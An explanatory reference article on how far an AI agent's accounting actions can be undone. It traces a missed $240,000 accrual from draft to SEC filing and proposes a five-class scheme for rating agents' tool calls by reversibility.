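# Reversible and Irreversible Actions in AI Agents for Finance: Editing a Draft and Finalizing a Quarterly Figure

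## How a quarterly figure goes from draft to final

An AI agent is an AI model that can act through software tools as well as answer in text. In a finance department, these tools are part of the company's accounting system and let the agent read invoices, draft entries and, in some products, record those entries in the official books. People can undo some of these actions completely. Other actions give a figure to managers, lenders or investors, who then use it to make decisions. Changing the figure in the software later does not reverse those decisions. The difference matters most at the end of a quarter, when a company turns three months of records into figures that its officers sign and publish.

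A company's official books are its general ledger, which lists all its accounts (cash, sales, wages, loans and so on) with a balance for each. The ledger changes through journal entries. Each entry has a date and at least two lines, a debit to one account and a credit to another, and its total debits must equal its total credits. Many entries follow directly from an invoice or a payment. An accrual records an expense in the period in which the company received the work or goods, even if the bill comes later. If contractors work in September and send their invoice in October, the September accounts need an accrual that debits contractor expense and credits a liability account for unbilled costs. Closing a period means locking a month or quarter so that ordinary users can no longer post entries to it. Accountants also use "the close" for the work that leads up to the lock, including accruals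 and reconciliations (comparisons of the ledger with bank statements and other records).

A tool call is one request by an agent to a piece of software, such as "post this journal entry". *Post a period end accrual from Claude*, a guide from the accounting software maker DualEntry, follows one accrual through its tool calls. The user gives Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a raw export such as a timesheet file, and Claude groups and adds up the amounts. It then calls search_entities to find each account's numeric ID, list_companies to find the right company, and save_record to post the entry. Claude can do only what the user's role permits. Similarly, an agent in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software, can call a tool that clicks a button on a form, with the same access as a person who has the same security rights.

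### What agents do in finance departments today

Pamarco, which makes precision components for the printing and packaging industries, has automated about 40% of its month-end close tasks across seven legal entities, according to a Microsoft case study reported in 2026 by PYMNTS, a payments and finance news outlet. Every hour, agents check which tasks are outstanding, run those whose preceding tasks are complete and email the results. Employees handle exceptions and approvals. The 40% is a share of tasks, which may be very different from the share of working hours, and it comes from Microsoft, which sells such software. PYMNTS also reports that 90% of chief financial officers (CFOs) say difficulty connecting systems is a barrier to further automation, up from 67% in 2025.

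Garner Health, which helps businesses with healthcare costs, has almost 750 employees but only four people in accounting. Its CFO, Jake Shuster, says in CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority* that the company uses Claude to generate its bank reconciliations, monthly close processes and forecasts. It has also moved its books from QuickBooks to NetSuite, a larger accounting system, as it works towards public-company standards. Shuster says the accountants still need to know what good work looks like. He does not say whether Claude posts entries itself or prepares them for an accountant to post, which anyone judging the design would want to know first.

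Kenneth Paqvalén, CFO of the finance-software company Aptitude Software, told CFO Upside that analyzing data, making a recommendation, preparing a journal entry for a person to approve and acting autonomously carry different risks and need different controls. Vendors give their agents different amounts of autonomy. Maxio, a billing platform, launched seven agents that prepare actions for human approval (Bacudo, 2026, *Maxio launches AI agents for finance teams in billing*). Digits (2026) describes a more autonomous system, whose bookkeeping models book transactions as they arrive and show an accountant the exceptions. When a transaction seems to need spreading over several months, the system drafts a schedule and waits for approval. Once a person approves the schedule, the software maintains the monthly entries without asking again, so one approval can cover entries in many later periods.

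### The example company

This example uses an invented company, a small listed business in the United States with a bank loan. Its third quarter ended on September 30, and its books show the following.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue for the quarter | $12.0m |
| Pre-tax income for the quarter | $1.0m |
| EBITDA for the trailing twelve months | $6.0m |
| Debt | $17.4m |
| Most debt that the loan agreement allows | 3.0 times trailing twelve-month EBITDA |
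| Expense that the agent has missed | $240,000 |

EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) is a company's profit before it subtracts interest, taxes and the share of long-lived assets' cost charged to each period. Lenders use it as a rough measure of the earnings a business could use to make its debt payments. "Trailing twelve months" means the latest four quarters added together.

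The missed $240,000 expense is for contractors who worked in September but had not sent an invoice by the end of the month. The company's agent prepares the accruals, and it prepared none for this work. The expense is an ordinary operating cost and should reduce both pre-tax income and EBITDA, but the amounts in the table leave it out.

### From draft to filing

Finalizing a figure means taking any step after which others may rely on it. Posting, closing the period, signing off, publishing and filing all count, so the company's pre-tax income becomes final in stages.

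A quarterly figure starts as a draft, a saved figure or entry that does not yet count in the official books or reports. The agent or any accountant with edit rights can overwrite or delete it. Adding the contractors' work takes one new draft entry. In DualEntry's workflow, Claude shows the finished entry as a table before posting anything, and the guide calls this the last point at which a mistake has no consequences.

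During review, a second person compares the draft with the evidence behind it. Segregation of duties bars whoever prepares an entry from also approving it, so the reviewer returns a faulty draft to the preparer instead of editing it. DualEntry suggests four checks: that the entry balances, that debits and credits are on the correct sides, that the account IDs match the ones the user confirmed, and that the date is the intended period end. All four apply only to an entry that exists. Nobody drafted an accrual for the contractors, so these checks would not reveal the missing $240,000. A reviewer would find it only by looking outside the draft, for instance at last quarter's contractor costs or at the open purchase orders.

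Posting enters the journal entry in the general ledger, which changes account balances. The checks before posting vary even within one product. DualEntry's built-in assistant previews a proposed entry, and nothing reaches the ledger until the user posts it. But if Claude calls save_record, the entry goes into the ledger at once, with no draft stage or request for confirmation. While the period is open, anyone with posting rights, including the agent, can still change pre-tax income by adding entries, but not by overwriting posted ones. They can post a late accrual for the contractors, dated September 30. If a posted entry is wrong, they can post a correcting entry that offsets or amends it, and the original stays on record.

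Accountants also routinely "reverse" most accruals on the first day of the next period, not to correct a mistake but to avoid counting the expense twice when the invoice arrives. The reversal swaps the accrual's debits and credits. DualEntry can schedule the reversal in the same tool call that posts the accrual. The guide warns that a user who doesn't notice the scheduled reversal and posts another by hand will reverse the accrual twice.

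The company then closes the period, which prevents different changes depending on the software and its settings. In NetSuite, closing a period changes its status from Open to Closed and prevents posting to the general ledger, according to NetSuite's *Allow Non-posting Changes in Closed Periods by Default* (2025). A company can also lock the transactions in a period it has not closed. Users with the Override Period Restrictions permission can still change locked transactions, but everyone else needs someone to unlock them first, according to *Unlocking Period Transactions* from Oracle, which owns NetSuite. If the period is closed, someone must reopen it before anyone can unlock its transactions.

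Other systems handle it differently:

- IFS's *Close Period* describes closing a period to some groups of users while those who reconcile it keep access. A company can reopen a fully closed period to enter more vouchers, though these may upset the reconciliation.
- MYOB's *Opening Financial Periods* describes a checkbox that decides who can post to a closed period. With the box ticked, only users in the Financial Supervisor role can; with the box clear, any user can. MYOB's *Closing Financial Periods* adds that a user can reopen a period after closing it by mistake.
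- Sage Intacct's *Adjustments cannot be entered in locked periods* describes a permanent lock. Once a company locks a closed statutory reporting period, nobody can reopen it or post adjustments to it, so the books stay in agreement with the official reports.

The word "Closed" on a screen is weak evidence that an agent cannot post. In an MYOB system with the box unchecked, that status does not stop any user from posting.

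Organizations also set their own limits through the close calendar. The University of Washington (2025) told its departments that they could submit journal corrections from day 6 until 2 p.m. on day 10 of its year-end close, and that they could not post journals after day 10. According to UC San Diego's *Ledger Close Dates*, subledgers (the detailed ledgers that feed the general ledger) never reopen after they close, and the university reopens its general ledger only for its health system. To record the late $240,000 accrual in the third quarter, the example company now needs someone with the authority to reopen September. It could instead record the accrual in the fourth quarter, which would leave the third-quarter figure unchanged.

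If a company has subsidiaries, its group accountants next consolidate the accounts by combining the separate books and removing transactions between group members. They can change a reported amount at this step without touching any subsidiary's ledger. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US public companies, reminds them in *Audit Focus* that fraudulent misstatements often involve unauthorized journal entries or adjustments to reported amounts that appear in no formal journal entry. An agent that can edit the consolidation workbook can therefore change the figure even if the ledger is locked.

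At sign-off, the CFO and the chief executive take responsibility for the figures. US law requires both to certify each quarterly report, and the outside auditor reviews the quarterly statements before the company files them. Any of these people can still stop the process and send the pre-tax income figure back. The finance team then reopens the period or adjusts the consolidation, and repeats the reviews that depended on the old number. Delegating the preparation does not transfer responsibility, and Paqvalén told CFO Upside that "the CFO remains accountable."

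The earnings release is a public announcement of the main results, and companies often issue it before the full report. Before the release, the company can change pre-tax income by changing its own records. Afterward, investors and analysts already have the number, so the company can only publish a second one and explain why the first was wrong.

Filing puts the full statements on the official record. A US company that reports quarterly files Form 10-Q with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. The company can correct the figure by filing an amended report, but the original filing stays public. If the error is material (large or important enough to affect the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts), the company may have to restate, which means correcting financial statements it has already issued. By then it may also have sent the same quarter's numbers to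 its bank to show that it keeps to the 3.0 limit, and a wrong figure can have legal and market effects outside accountants' control.

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible

An action is reversible if whoever acted can fully restore the earlier state and no outsider has yet seen or used the changed state, as when editing a draft. An action is compensable if nobody can erase it but a further action can make up for it with a known, limited amount of time or money. The usual example is posting to an open period, where a correcting entry repairs the balance and takes an accountant some time. An action is irreversible if no later action can restore the earlier state or make up for the consequences. These three categories are enough to follow a figure through the quarter, but sorting an agent's individual tool calls requires five.

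Vendors use the words more loosely. DualEntry tells users to treat "post it" as an irreversible instruction. That is prudent advice for someone about to type it, but under the definitions above, the posting is compensable as long as the period is open and nobody outside has used the balance. Much depends on the second condition, since the same entry can be easy to correct on October 3 but no longer compensable in November, after the company has published a profit that includes it.

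Accounting software may let a user reopen a closed period, but it cannot undo what others did with the figure in the meantime. Suppose the example company discovers the contractors' invoice after filing, reopens September and posts the $240,000. The ledger is now correct, but investors may already have bought shares because of the earnings release, and the bank has already made decisions using the old EBITDA.

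An action that the software cannot undo may also be easy to correct. A company that finds a small error in a period it has permanently locked in Sage Intacct cannot reopen that period, but it may be able to correct the error with an entry in the next one, with little effort and no harm to anyone. Whether an agent's action is safe to take without approval therefore depends less on whether the software has a "reopen" button than on who will have seen the figure, and what they will have done with it, by the time someone notices the mistake.

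## What depends on a finalized figure, and what a correction costs

The missing contractor expense changes both the example company's pre-tax income for the quarter and its trailing twelve-month EBITDA. Pre-tax income affects the tax calculation and the results that investors see, while EBITDA determines whether the company has complied with its loan agreement.

| | Expense missing | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
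| Pre-tax income for the quarter | $1,000,000 | $760,000 |
| Federal income tax at 21% | $210,000 | $159,600 |
| Net income for the quarter | $790,000 | $600,400 |
| Trailing twelve-month EBITDA | $6.00m | $5.76m |
| Debt divided by EBITDA | 2.90 | 3.02 |

The tax row assumes that the company can deduct the expense this year, and it leaves out state taxes.

### Who uses the figure

The first people to use a finalized figure work inside the company, starting with the group accountants if it has subsidiaries. If an agent corrects a subsidiary's ledger after consolidation, the group's figure doesn't change until someone loads the new balances.

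The tax department uses the profit to estimate how much income tax to pay during the year. With the expense missing, the company might overpay by up to $50,400. The overpayment is compensable because the company can lower a later instalment or claim the excess back on its annual return.

Bonuses are harder to take back. Suppose the company pays its two top executives a total of $60,000 for any quarter in which pre-tax income reaches $900,000. They qualify for the bonus on the reported income of $1.0m but not on the corrected $760,000. If the error is found after the bonus is paid, the company has to ask them to return money they may have spent.

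Outside the company, the bank receives a compliance certificate, in which an officer confirms that the company has kept to the loan's terms. Investors receive the earnings release, often with guidance, the company's forecast of its coming results. If the company bases its fourth-quarter guidance on third-quarter figures that omit $240,000 of costs, it may have to correct both the forecast and the third-quarter result.

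The company then files Form 10-Q, which is due 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends, depending on the company's type. For a quarter ending September 30, the 45-day deadline is November 14. Under section 302 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the CEO and CFO each certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results. They also take responsibility for the controls behind the report and confirm that they have evaluated whether the company's disclosure controls work.

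An officer who did not know about the missing accrual has not knowingly signed a false statement about profit. The part of the certification about controls is more demanding because it also covers the agent's work. An officer who cannot explain how the company would notice that its agent had failed to draft an accrual has little basis for signing that part.

### The loan calculation

Using the figures in the books, the ratio is $17.4m ÷ $6.0m = 2.90, which is within the 3.0 limit, so the CFO signs the certificate. With the expense included, the ratio is $17.4m ÷ $5.76m = 3.02, which means the company was over its limit on September 30, although it told the bank it was not.

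The agent's omission did not cause the breach. The contractors did the work in September, so true EBITDA was $5.76m whether or not anyone recorded the cost. But the omission hid the breach and used up the time in which the company could have dealt with it cheaply:

- Before September 30, the company could have repaid $120,000 of the loan. That would have cut its debt to $17.28m, exactly 3.0 times $5.76m.
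- In October, with the figure still a draft, a repayment could no longer change the September 30 ratio. The company could still have asked the bank for a waiver (a promise not to act on the breach) before it signed anything.
- After the certificate has gone out, the company needs the same waiver from a bank to which it has given a wrong certificate. Many loan agreements treat a materially false certificate as a default in its own right.

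The bank may settle for a fee or a higher interest rate, but it may also have the right to demand its money back. Under US accounting rules, if a breach at the balance sheet date gives the lender that right, the borrower generally has to show the long-term debt as current (due within a year), unless the lender gives up the right for more than a year. One missing entry of $240,000 could therefore leave up to $17.4m of debt under the wrong heading.

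Recording the expense in the fourth quarter would make the trailing total at December 31 correct, since that total covers both quarters, but the September certificate would still be wrong.

The finance team can also use this calculation before the close to see how large an error would matter. With $17.4m of debt, the company needs EBITDA of at least $5.8m, so missing more than $200,000 of expenses would produce a false pass. An overstatement of just over $100,000 would be enough to trigger an unearned bonus.

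### The plan for semiannual reports

Form 10-Q may become optional. On May 5, 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed letting companies file one semiannual report, on a new Form 10-S, in place of the three quarterly ones. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) lists the plan as a proposed rule, and it was still not final on November 23, when the law firm A&O Shearman published *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). The firm expects the SEC to finalize some proposals in early 2027 but doesn't say whether this is one of them. Corso (2026) reported in *PCAOB Floats Change That Could Aid Semiannual Reporting* that the PCAOB proposed a related change to its own rules on November 3.

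Each year, a company would choose between quarterly and semiannual reporting by checking a box on its annual report, and could not switch until the next year, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). Form 10-S would contain the same information as Form 10-Q but cover six months, and companies would have the same 40 or 45 days to file it. An auditor would have to review the statements but not audit them, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Public Companies* (2026).

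If the example company chose this option, its third quarter would have no Form 10-Q. Other people would still want the figure:

- Debt agreements typically require quarterly information, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting*, which expects most large and mid-sized companies to keep reporting quarterly.
- The proposal does not touch stock exchange rules, and the National Law Review points out that Nasdaq requires its listed companies to distribute quarterly financial information.
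- Companies could go on publishing quarterly results in earnings releases, according to Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda*.

The third-quarter number could therefore reach the bank and the market without the auditor's review and the officers' certifications that now accompany Form 10-Q. The company would have one fewer filing to amend if the number were wrong. But fewer mandatory checks could catch the agent's mistakes before the number was released, and the company would have to decide which of the checks no longer required to keep voluntarily.

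### The ladder of corrections

How a company corrects a figure depends on how far the figure has traveled.

| Correction | What triggers it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Change the draft | An error in an entry that nobody has posted | An edit and another look by the reviewer |
| Post a correcting entry | An error in a posted entry, or a missing one, while the period is open | A new entry with its own evidence and approval |
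| Reopen the period | An error found after the close but before the company issues its statements | Permission to reopen, the entry, and a repeat of every report and review that used the old balance |
| Revise prior figures in the next report | An error too small to make the issued statements materially wrong, but too large to put right in the current period without distorting it | Corrected figures for the earlier period and an explanation |
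| Restate issued accounts | An error that makes the issued statements materially wrong | A public warning on Form 8-K and, usually, an amended report |

The first three corrections mostly take staff time, which gets scarcer as the filing deadline approaches. Once the company has issued its statements, the choice of correction depends on how material the error is. If it is immaterial to both the old period and the current one, the company can record the correction in the current period. Accountants call a revision in the next report a "little r" restatement and a full correction of issued accounts a "Big R" restatement.

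A full restatement usually starts with a warning on Form 8-K, which companies use to announce significant events between their regular reports. Under Item 4.02 of the form, a company must file within four business days after its board, a board committee or an authorized officer concludes that investors should no longer rely on its financial statements because of an error. The filing must identify the statements and describe the facts. A notice from the outside auditor that investors should no longer rely on its report or review can create the same duty.

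The four days run from the conclusion, so a company may first spend time working out how large the error is. It may also file the warning before it has the corrected numbers, which leaves investors and the bank knowing that the old profit is wrong but not what the right one is. For an agent, reporting an error quickly and correcting it quickly are therefore separate tasks. The agent can tell the CFO about the contractors' invoice within seconds, but deciding that investors can no longer rely on the Form 10-Q is a legal judgment for the company's officers and board.

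### How to judge whether an error is material

Under the US Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. John White, a former director of the SEC division that oversees company filings, told an SEC advisory committee in March 2024 that this was still the law. He stressed that the test is what an investor *would* find important, not what one *could*, according to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality*.

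Accountants have often used a simpler rule of thumb, treating an error below 5% as immaterial unless something egregious lies behind it, such as theft by senior managers. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) describes a hypothetical company whose errors overstate net income by 4%. The company and its auditor decide the errors can go uncorrected because they fall below 5%. SEC staff reject that reasoning. They accept 5% as a first step in judging materiality, but write that relying on any percentage alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law." The bulletin is the staff's interpretation, not a rule.

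The staff want companies to look at the percentage first and then the circumstances. A small error may be material if it hides a change in earnings trends, turns a loss into a profit or conceals a failure to meet analysts' expectations. The same is true if it affects compliance with a loan agreement or helps managers qualify for a bonus. Materiality can also depend on whether the company could have measured the item precisely or had to estimate it.

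The choice of percentage is itself a judgment. The missing $240,000 is:

- 24% of the quarter's reported pre-tax income (and almost 32% of the corrected figure)
- about 6% of pre-tax income for the year, if the other three quarters also bring in about $1.0m each
- 4% of trailing twelve-month EBITDA
- 2% of the quarter's revenue.

Someone who wanted to call the error immaterial could choose either of the last two. Using the annual figure is also defensible. Under US accounting standards, a company correcting an error in a quarter should compare it with estimated income for the full year and with the trend of earnings, because a single quarter's profit can be small enough to make almost any error look large.

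But the annual comparison does not help the example company much, because 6% is still above the rule of thumb. The error's effect on the trend is worse. Suppose the company's true pre-tax income is $760,000 in both the third and fourth quarters. If it leaves the third quarter alone and records the missing expense in the fourth, it will report $1.0m and then $520,000, a fall of 48% even though its true profit did not change. The error also hides a broken loan limit and leads to an unearned bonus, both of which are on the SEC staff's list. The company would struggle to defend the error as immaterial and would probably have to issue a restatement.

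Companies judge errors immaterial more often than the 5% rule would suggest. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson studied companies' correspondence with the SEC about accounting errors. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers judged the error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often in several periods and by a wide margin. The managers tended to admit this openly. The SEC had asked about these cases, so they may not be typical, and the study does not show that the managers were wrong. Still, yearly counts of restatements are a poor measure of how often companies publish wrong figures, because errors that managers judge immaterial may never be counted. A low number of restatements at companies that use agents would therefore be weak evidence that the agents are accurate.

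The SEC staff also tell companies in the bulletin to consider each error by itself and then all of them together, which matters for an agent that handles many small items. A material error in one line makes the statements misleading even if another error offsets it. For example, revenue may be materially too high and expenses too high by the same amount, which leaves profit unchanged. An agent that reports only the net effect of its errors on profit would miss this.

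The staff also believe that investors would care if a company made a practice of deliberately misstating earnings by amounts just below a threshold. A company that programs its agent to ignore every difference under 5% should expect questions, especially if the ignored differences mostly raise profit. It is safer to base the limit on the decisions that depend on the figure. For the example company, that means setting a fixed amount well below $100,000, recalculating it each quarter, and having a person review the total of the differences the agent ignored.

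### When executives have to pay money back

SEC Rule 10D-1 requires US stock exchanges to make their listed companies recover some pay from current and former executive officers after a restatement. The rule covers pay that depends on a financial measure, such as profit or the share price. The company has to recover the pre-tax difference between what the officers received and what they would have received on the corrected figures. In the example, that is the whole $60,000.

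Two executives would owe the money even if nobody had done anything wrong and they had never heard of the missing accrual. The company may not insure or compensate them for the loss, and it can skip recovery only in narrow cases, such as when paying outside parties to enforce it would cost more than the amount to be recovered.

The rule also covers "little r" revisions, in which a company corrects the old figures in its next report. It does not require recovery when an error is so small that the company can record it in the current period without changing earlier figures. Executives who help judge whether an error is material can therefore be deciding whether they keep their own bonuses, which is a good reason to involve the audit committee (the board members who oversee the accounts) and the outside auditor.

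The rule covers the three completed fiscal years before the date on which the company is required to prepare the restatement. On that wording, a bonus for this year's third quarter is covered if the date falls next January but not if it falls in December. The date is when the company concludes, or reasonably should have concluded, that it must restate, whichever is earlier, so it cannot choose its year by delaying the decision. A company can also write a stricter policy. The SEC proposed new rules on executive pay on November 13, 2026, but Mayer Brown's *SEC Proposes New Executive Comp Disclosure Rules* (2026) describes them as changes to what companies disclose about pay, including its recovery.

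### Laws against silent changes to the books

Errors too small to require a restatement can still break the law. US securities law requires public companies to keep books that reflect their transactions accurately "in reasonable detail," and the SEC staff say this duty does not depend on materiality. They suggest considering how significant the error is, how it arose, what it would cost to correct and how clear the accounting rules are. Insignificant errors from the normal running of a system generally do not breach this duty, but errors that senior managers leave in place to manage earnings almost certainly do.

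The staff write that failing to correct an error is unlikely to be reasonable if the correction involves little cost or delay. An agent can draft a correcting entry in seconds, so a company that uses one has less excuse for leaving small known errors uncorrected, though it still has to pay someone to review the entries.

German law also regulates how a company makes the correction. Section 239 of the Commercial Code forbids altering an entry so that its original content can no longer be determined. It also forbids changes that leave it uncertain whether something was in the record from the start or was added later. Suppose a German company posts an accrual of €100,000 that should have been €10,000. If an agent overwrites the amount, the ledger balance becomes correct, but the company has broken the law because the original figure is no longer visible. If the agent reverses the entry and posts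 a new one, the balance is also correct and the original entry stays in the record.

The GoBD, the German finance ministry's principles for keeping electronic books and records, apply this to software by requiring systems to log changes and keep earlier versions readable. Files in an ordinary folder usually fail this requirement unless the company adds safeguards, which is a problem for agents that keep their workings in spreadsheets.

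German accounting programs often have a separate command, *Festschreibung* ("fixing in writing"), that makes entries permanent. A bookkeeper can edit or delete an entry before this step, but afterward can correct it only with a reversal and a new entry. Some programs include entries in the account balances before they are permanent, so a manager may be reading a profit figure that an agent can still change without a trace. Companies shouldn't leave entries in that state for months, because the GoBD, Germany's rules for digital bookkeeping, also require them to record transactions promptly. Anyone who connects an agent to such a program should find out which tool call makes entries permanent and treat it as a finalizing step, even if the entries already appear in reports.

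### A correction that came within the hour

The ride-hailing company Lyft published its results for the fourth quarter of 2023 at 4:05 p.m. Eastern time on February 13, 2024, and filed the release with the SEC, according to the shareholders' complaint published by Rosen Law Firm (2024). In the release, Lyft forecast that its adjusted EBITDA margin, measured against the total amount it bills riders, would grow by about 500 basis points, or 5 percentage points, in 2024. The correct figure was 50 basis points, or half a percentage point, as Lyft (2024) stated in its corrected release.

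Lyft's mistaken forecast implied a margin of 6.6% instead of the correct 2.1%. Its shares had closed at $12.13, according to Fox Business' *Lyft's earnings report typo sends shares soaring*. They rose 67% in half an hour, as Claims Journal (2024) reported, and peaked at $20.25.

According to Axios' *Lyft's adventures in after-hours stock trading* (2024), CFO Erin Brewer gave the forecast as 50 basis points 17 minutes into Lyft's call with analysts. At 24 minutes, in answer to an analyst, she confirmed that the release was wrong. The call was due to start at 4:30 p.m., so the first correct figure came at about 4:47 p.m., 42 minutes after the release. The shares gave up most of their gain that evening, but by then investors had traded about 45 million of them after hours, compared with fewer than 15 million on a typical full day.

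The next day the shares closed 35% higher, according to CBS News' *Typo in Lyft earnings sends shares aloft nearly 70%*, because the real results were good. That rise is a poor measure of the harm from the mistake. Anyone who bought at $20 on Tuesday evening was still losing money on Wednesday, while whoever sold to them had profited from a misplaced zero. Lyft's correction to its forecast did not reverse those trades.

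Shareholders sued Lyft in March 2024. A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2025, finding that they had not shown that 42 minutes was unreasonably long for a correction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lyft Beats Investor Lawsuit Over Typo in Company Press Release* (2025). The quick correction probably helped Lyft in court, but it did not help the people who had bought shares at the peak price.

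Lyft's chief executive, David Risher, blamed human error. The wrong number was a forecast, not an accounting figure, but an agent that drafts earnings releases could make the same mistake. A simple comparison could catch it, because the same release forecast a margin of 1.4% to 1.5% for the first quarter of 2024, which is hard to reconcile with 6.6% for the whole year.

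## Sorting the agent's operations by how far they can be undone

Lyft corrected its forecast within an hour, but it could not undo the trades investors had made in the meantime. The designer of a finance agent has to judge in advance which of its actions could have effects that can't be undone. Tool names such as "save", "lock" and "update" give little guidance, because they describe what happens to a record without indicating whether anyone could later restore it.

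### Questions to ask about every tool call

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have saved that state in full, the agent's own account must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. With a question about cost added, these requirements become a procedure for any tool call:

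1. Does the call change anything outside the agent's own working notes?
2. Did the system save the full earlier state? A log that records "amount edited" without the old amount is not enough.
3. Can the agent's own account write that state back? An agent may be able to read the old value in an audit log and still have no right to restore it.
4. Has any outsider seen or used the result?
5. If the agent cannot restore the earlier state, what would it cost to make up for the change, and until what date is that possible?

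The company has to decide who counts as an outsider. Investors and the bank clearly do. For a quarterly figure, it makes sense to count everyone except the people who prepare and review it, because only they can be relied on to know that it is a draft. A treasurer who reads EBITDA on a dashboard and decides to borrow more has used the figure, even though she works for the company. The company can call her and explain, so an action is usually compensable, not irreversible, if only internal readers have seen the figure.

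Suppose the example company's agent drafts the contractors' accrual but enters $24,000 instead of $240,000. While the entry is a draft, the agent can restore the earlier version, and only the accountants have seen the new one. Once the agent has posted the entry, it stays in the ledger, but a further entry for the missing $216,000 can correct the mistake. After September closes, someone with authority has to reopen the month before that further entry can be posted. If the CFO has already sent the bank a certificate, a further entry can't undo that. EBITDA of $5.976m gives a ratio of 2.91, so the CFO has wrongly told the bank that the company kept to its limit.

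The effort required to undo an operation should therefore be recorded with a deadline. Waghmare and Sufi include an optional field in their records for how long someone has to undo a call. For a finance agent, the deadline usually comes from the close calendar. It is the day the period closes or the day the figure leaves the company, whichever comes first.

### The five classes

The answers place each call in one of Waghmare and Sufi's five classes.

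| Class | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent |
| R1 | Restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of effort; the class includes changes to access rights and passwords |
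| R4 | Irreversible | The call discloses information, destroys something for good or has another consequence that nobody can take back or make up for |

R1, R2 and R4 match the terms reversible, compensable and irreversible. R0 separates looking from editing. R3 covers cases in which a remedy exists but the agent cannot carry it out alone or predict its cost.

If a call has several effects, the one hardest to undo determines its class. An unclassified call counts as R4. The classes don't account for software faults that make a tool do something other than what the agent asked.

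Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterward, but an incidental notification does not raise the class. A finance team should be stricter about incidental notifications. If saving an incorrect invoice also emails it to the customer, the customer has it whether or not the agent meant to send it.

### The classes applied to a quarterly close

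The ratings below are this reference's own and apply the five classes to the example company. Waghmare and Sufi did not make or check them. Several would change with different software or permissions.

| Operation | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read a ledger account | R0 | Nothing changes |
| Edit a draft accrual in a system that keeps earlier versions | R1 | The agent can restore the old version, and only the accountants have seen the new one |
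| Change the memo on a posted entry | R1 | The agent can put the old text back, if the system saved it |
| Edit a draft cell that feeds a management dashboard | R2 | Managers may have used the figure, but the company can tell them |
| Post an accrual while the period is open | R2 | A correcting entry makes up for it until the period closes |
| Delete a posted invoice while the period is open | R2 or R4 | The agent can enter the invoice again only if a full copy exists |
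| Give a user account the right to post | R3 | Changes to access rights belong in this class |
| Close September | R3 | Someone with authority has to reopen it |
| Reopen September | R3 | Accountants may have to repeat the close |
| Pay the $60,000 in bonuses | R3 | The company needs the executives to return the money |
| Permanently close September | R4 | Nobody can post to the month again |
| Email the bank a draft loan calculation | R4 | The bank has the number |
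| Publish the earnings release or file Form 10-Q | R4 | Investors may already have acted on the figure |

The table does not rate posting R3, although R3 literally includes any recovery that needs a person, and segregation of duties requires a second person to approve every correcting entry. Applying the definition literally would put posting an accrual in the same class as paying bonuses to people who may refuse to return them. The table therefore counts routine approval as part of making a correction and reserves R3 for cases in which someone has to decide whether recovery will happen at all. A more cautious company could reasonably rate posting R3.

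The ratings for closing a period depend most on the software. In NetSuite, a user who reopens a period must enter a justification, and the software automatically reopens any later closed periods, according to Oracle's *Reopening a Closed Period*. If the example company had closed both September and October, reopening September for the contractors would also reopen October, and the accountants might have to repeat closing tasks for both months.

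Oracle's *Opening and Closing Accounting Periods*, which covers its General Ledger software, lists Closed and Permanently Closed as separate states. Nobody can post to a period in either state, but a company can reopen one that is only Closed. Oracle's help for its E-Business Suite also warns that permanently closing one period permanently closes all earlier ones. An agent that permanently closes September would therefore also prevent any further posting to July and August.

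A period in Dynamics 365 Finance can be Open, On Hold or Permanently closed, according to Arctic IT's *How to specify which users can post to a period*. A company can also choose which users may post to a period, module by module. To classify a "close period" tool in such a system, the designer needs to know which status the tool sets and whether the agent's account can still post.

### Why a tool's name is not enough

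Sage Intacct's lock is less permanent than described earlier. A user can unlock a period by locking the one before it, according to Sage Intacct's *Lock closed periods*. If September is locked and an agent then locks August, that command also unlocks September.

A tool that edits transactions can vary just as much. In NetSuite, a user can change the memo on an invoice after the period has closed, but the software rejects a change to the amount or tax code, according to Oracle's *Transaction Edits in Closed, Locked Accounting Periods*. While the period is open, a user can change the amount or delete the invoice. The software therefore doesn't always enforce the usual accounting rule that a posted item stays on record and needs a correcting entry, so an agent with enough rights could remove the original.

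Waghmare and Sufi deal with this by classifying each tool by its broadest effect and then writing rules that lower the class for particular arguments. They recommend that each rule describe a narrow case known to be safe. For an invoice-editing tool, "R1 if the memo is the only field that changes" would be a good rule. "R1 unless the amount changes" would be a bad one because it would also assign R1 to edits that change the date, account or tax code, any of which can change profit.

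Optional arguments are easy to overlook. When Sufi reviewed some of the ratings with an AI model's help, the model suggested R0 for a tool that searches a web page, overlooking an option that writes the results to a file. A tool that displays a ledger report may similarly have an option to email the report or save it over an existing file.

An operation's class can change over time even if its arguments stay the same. In the French version of Business Central, Microsoft's software for smaller companies, a user can reopen a closed month only until its fiscal year closes, according to Microsoft's *Reopen Accounting Periods*. A September close can therefore be undone in October but may not be reversible the following spring. Posting an accrual also changes class when the company releases its earnings. A company that stores one fixed class per tool should at least review the list at each year-end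 close and earnings release.

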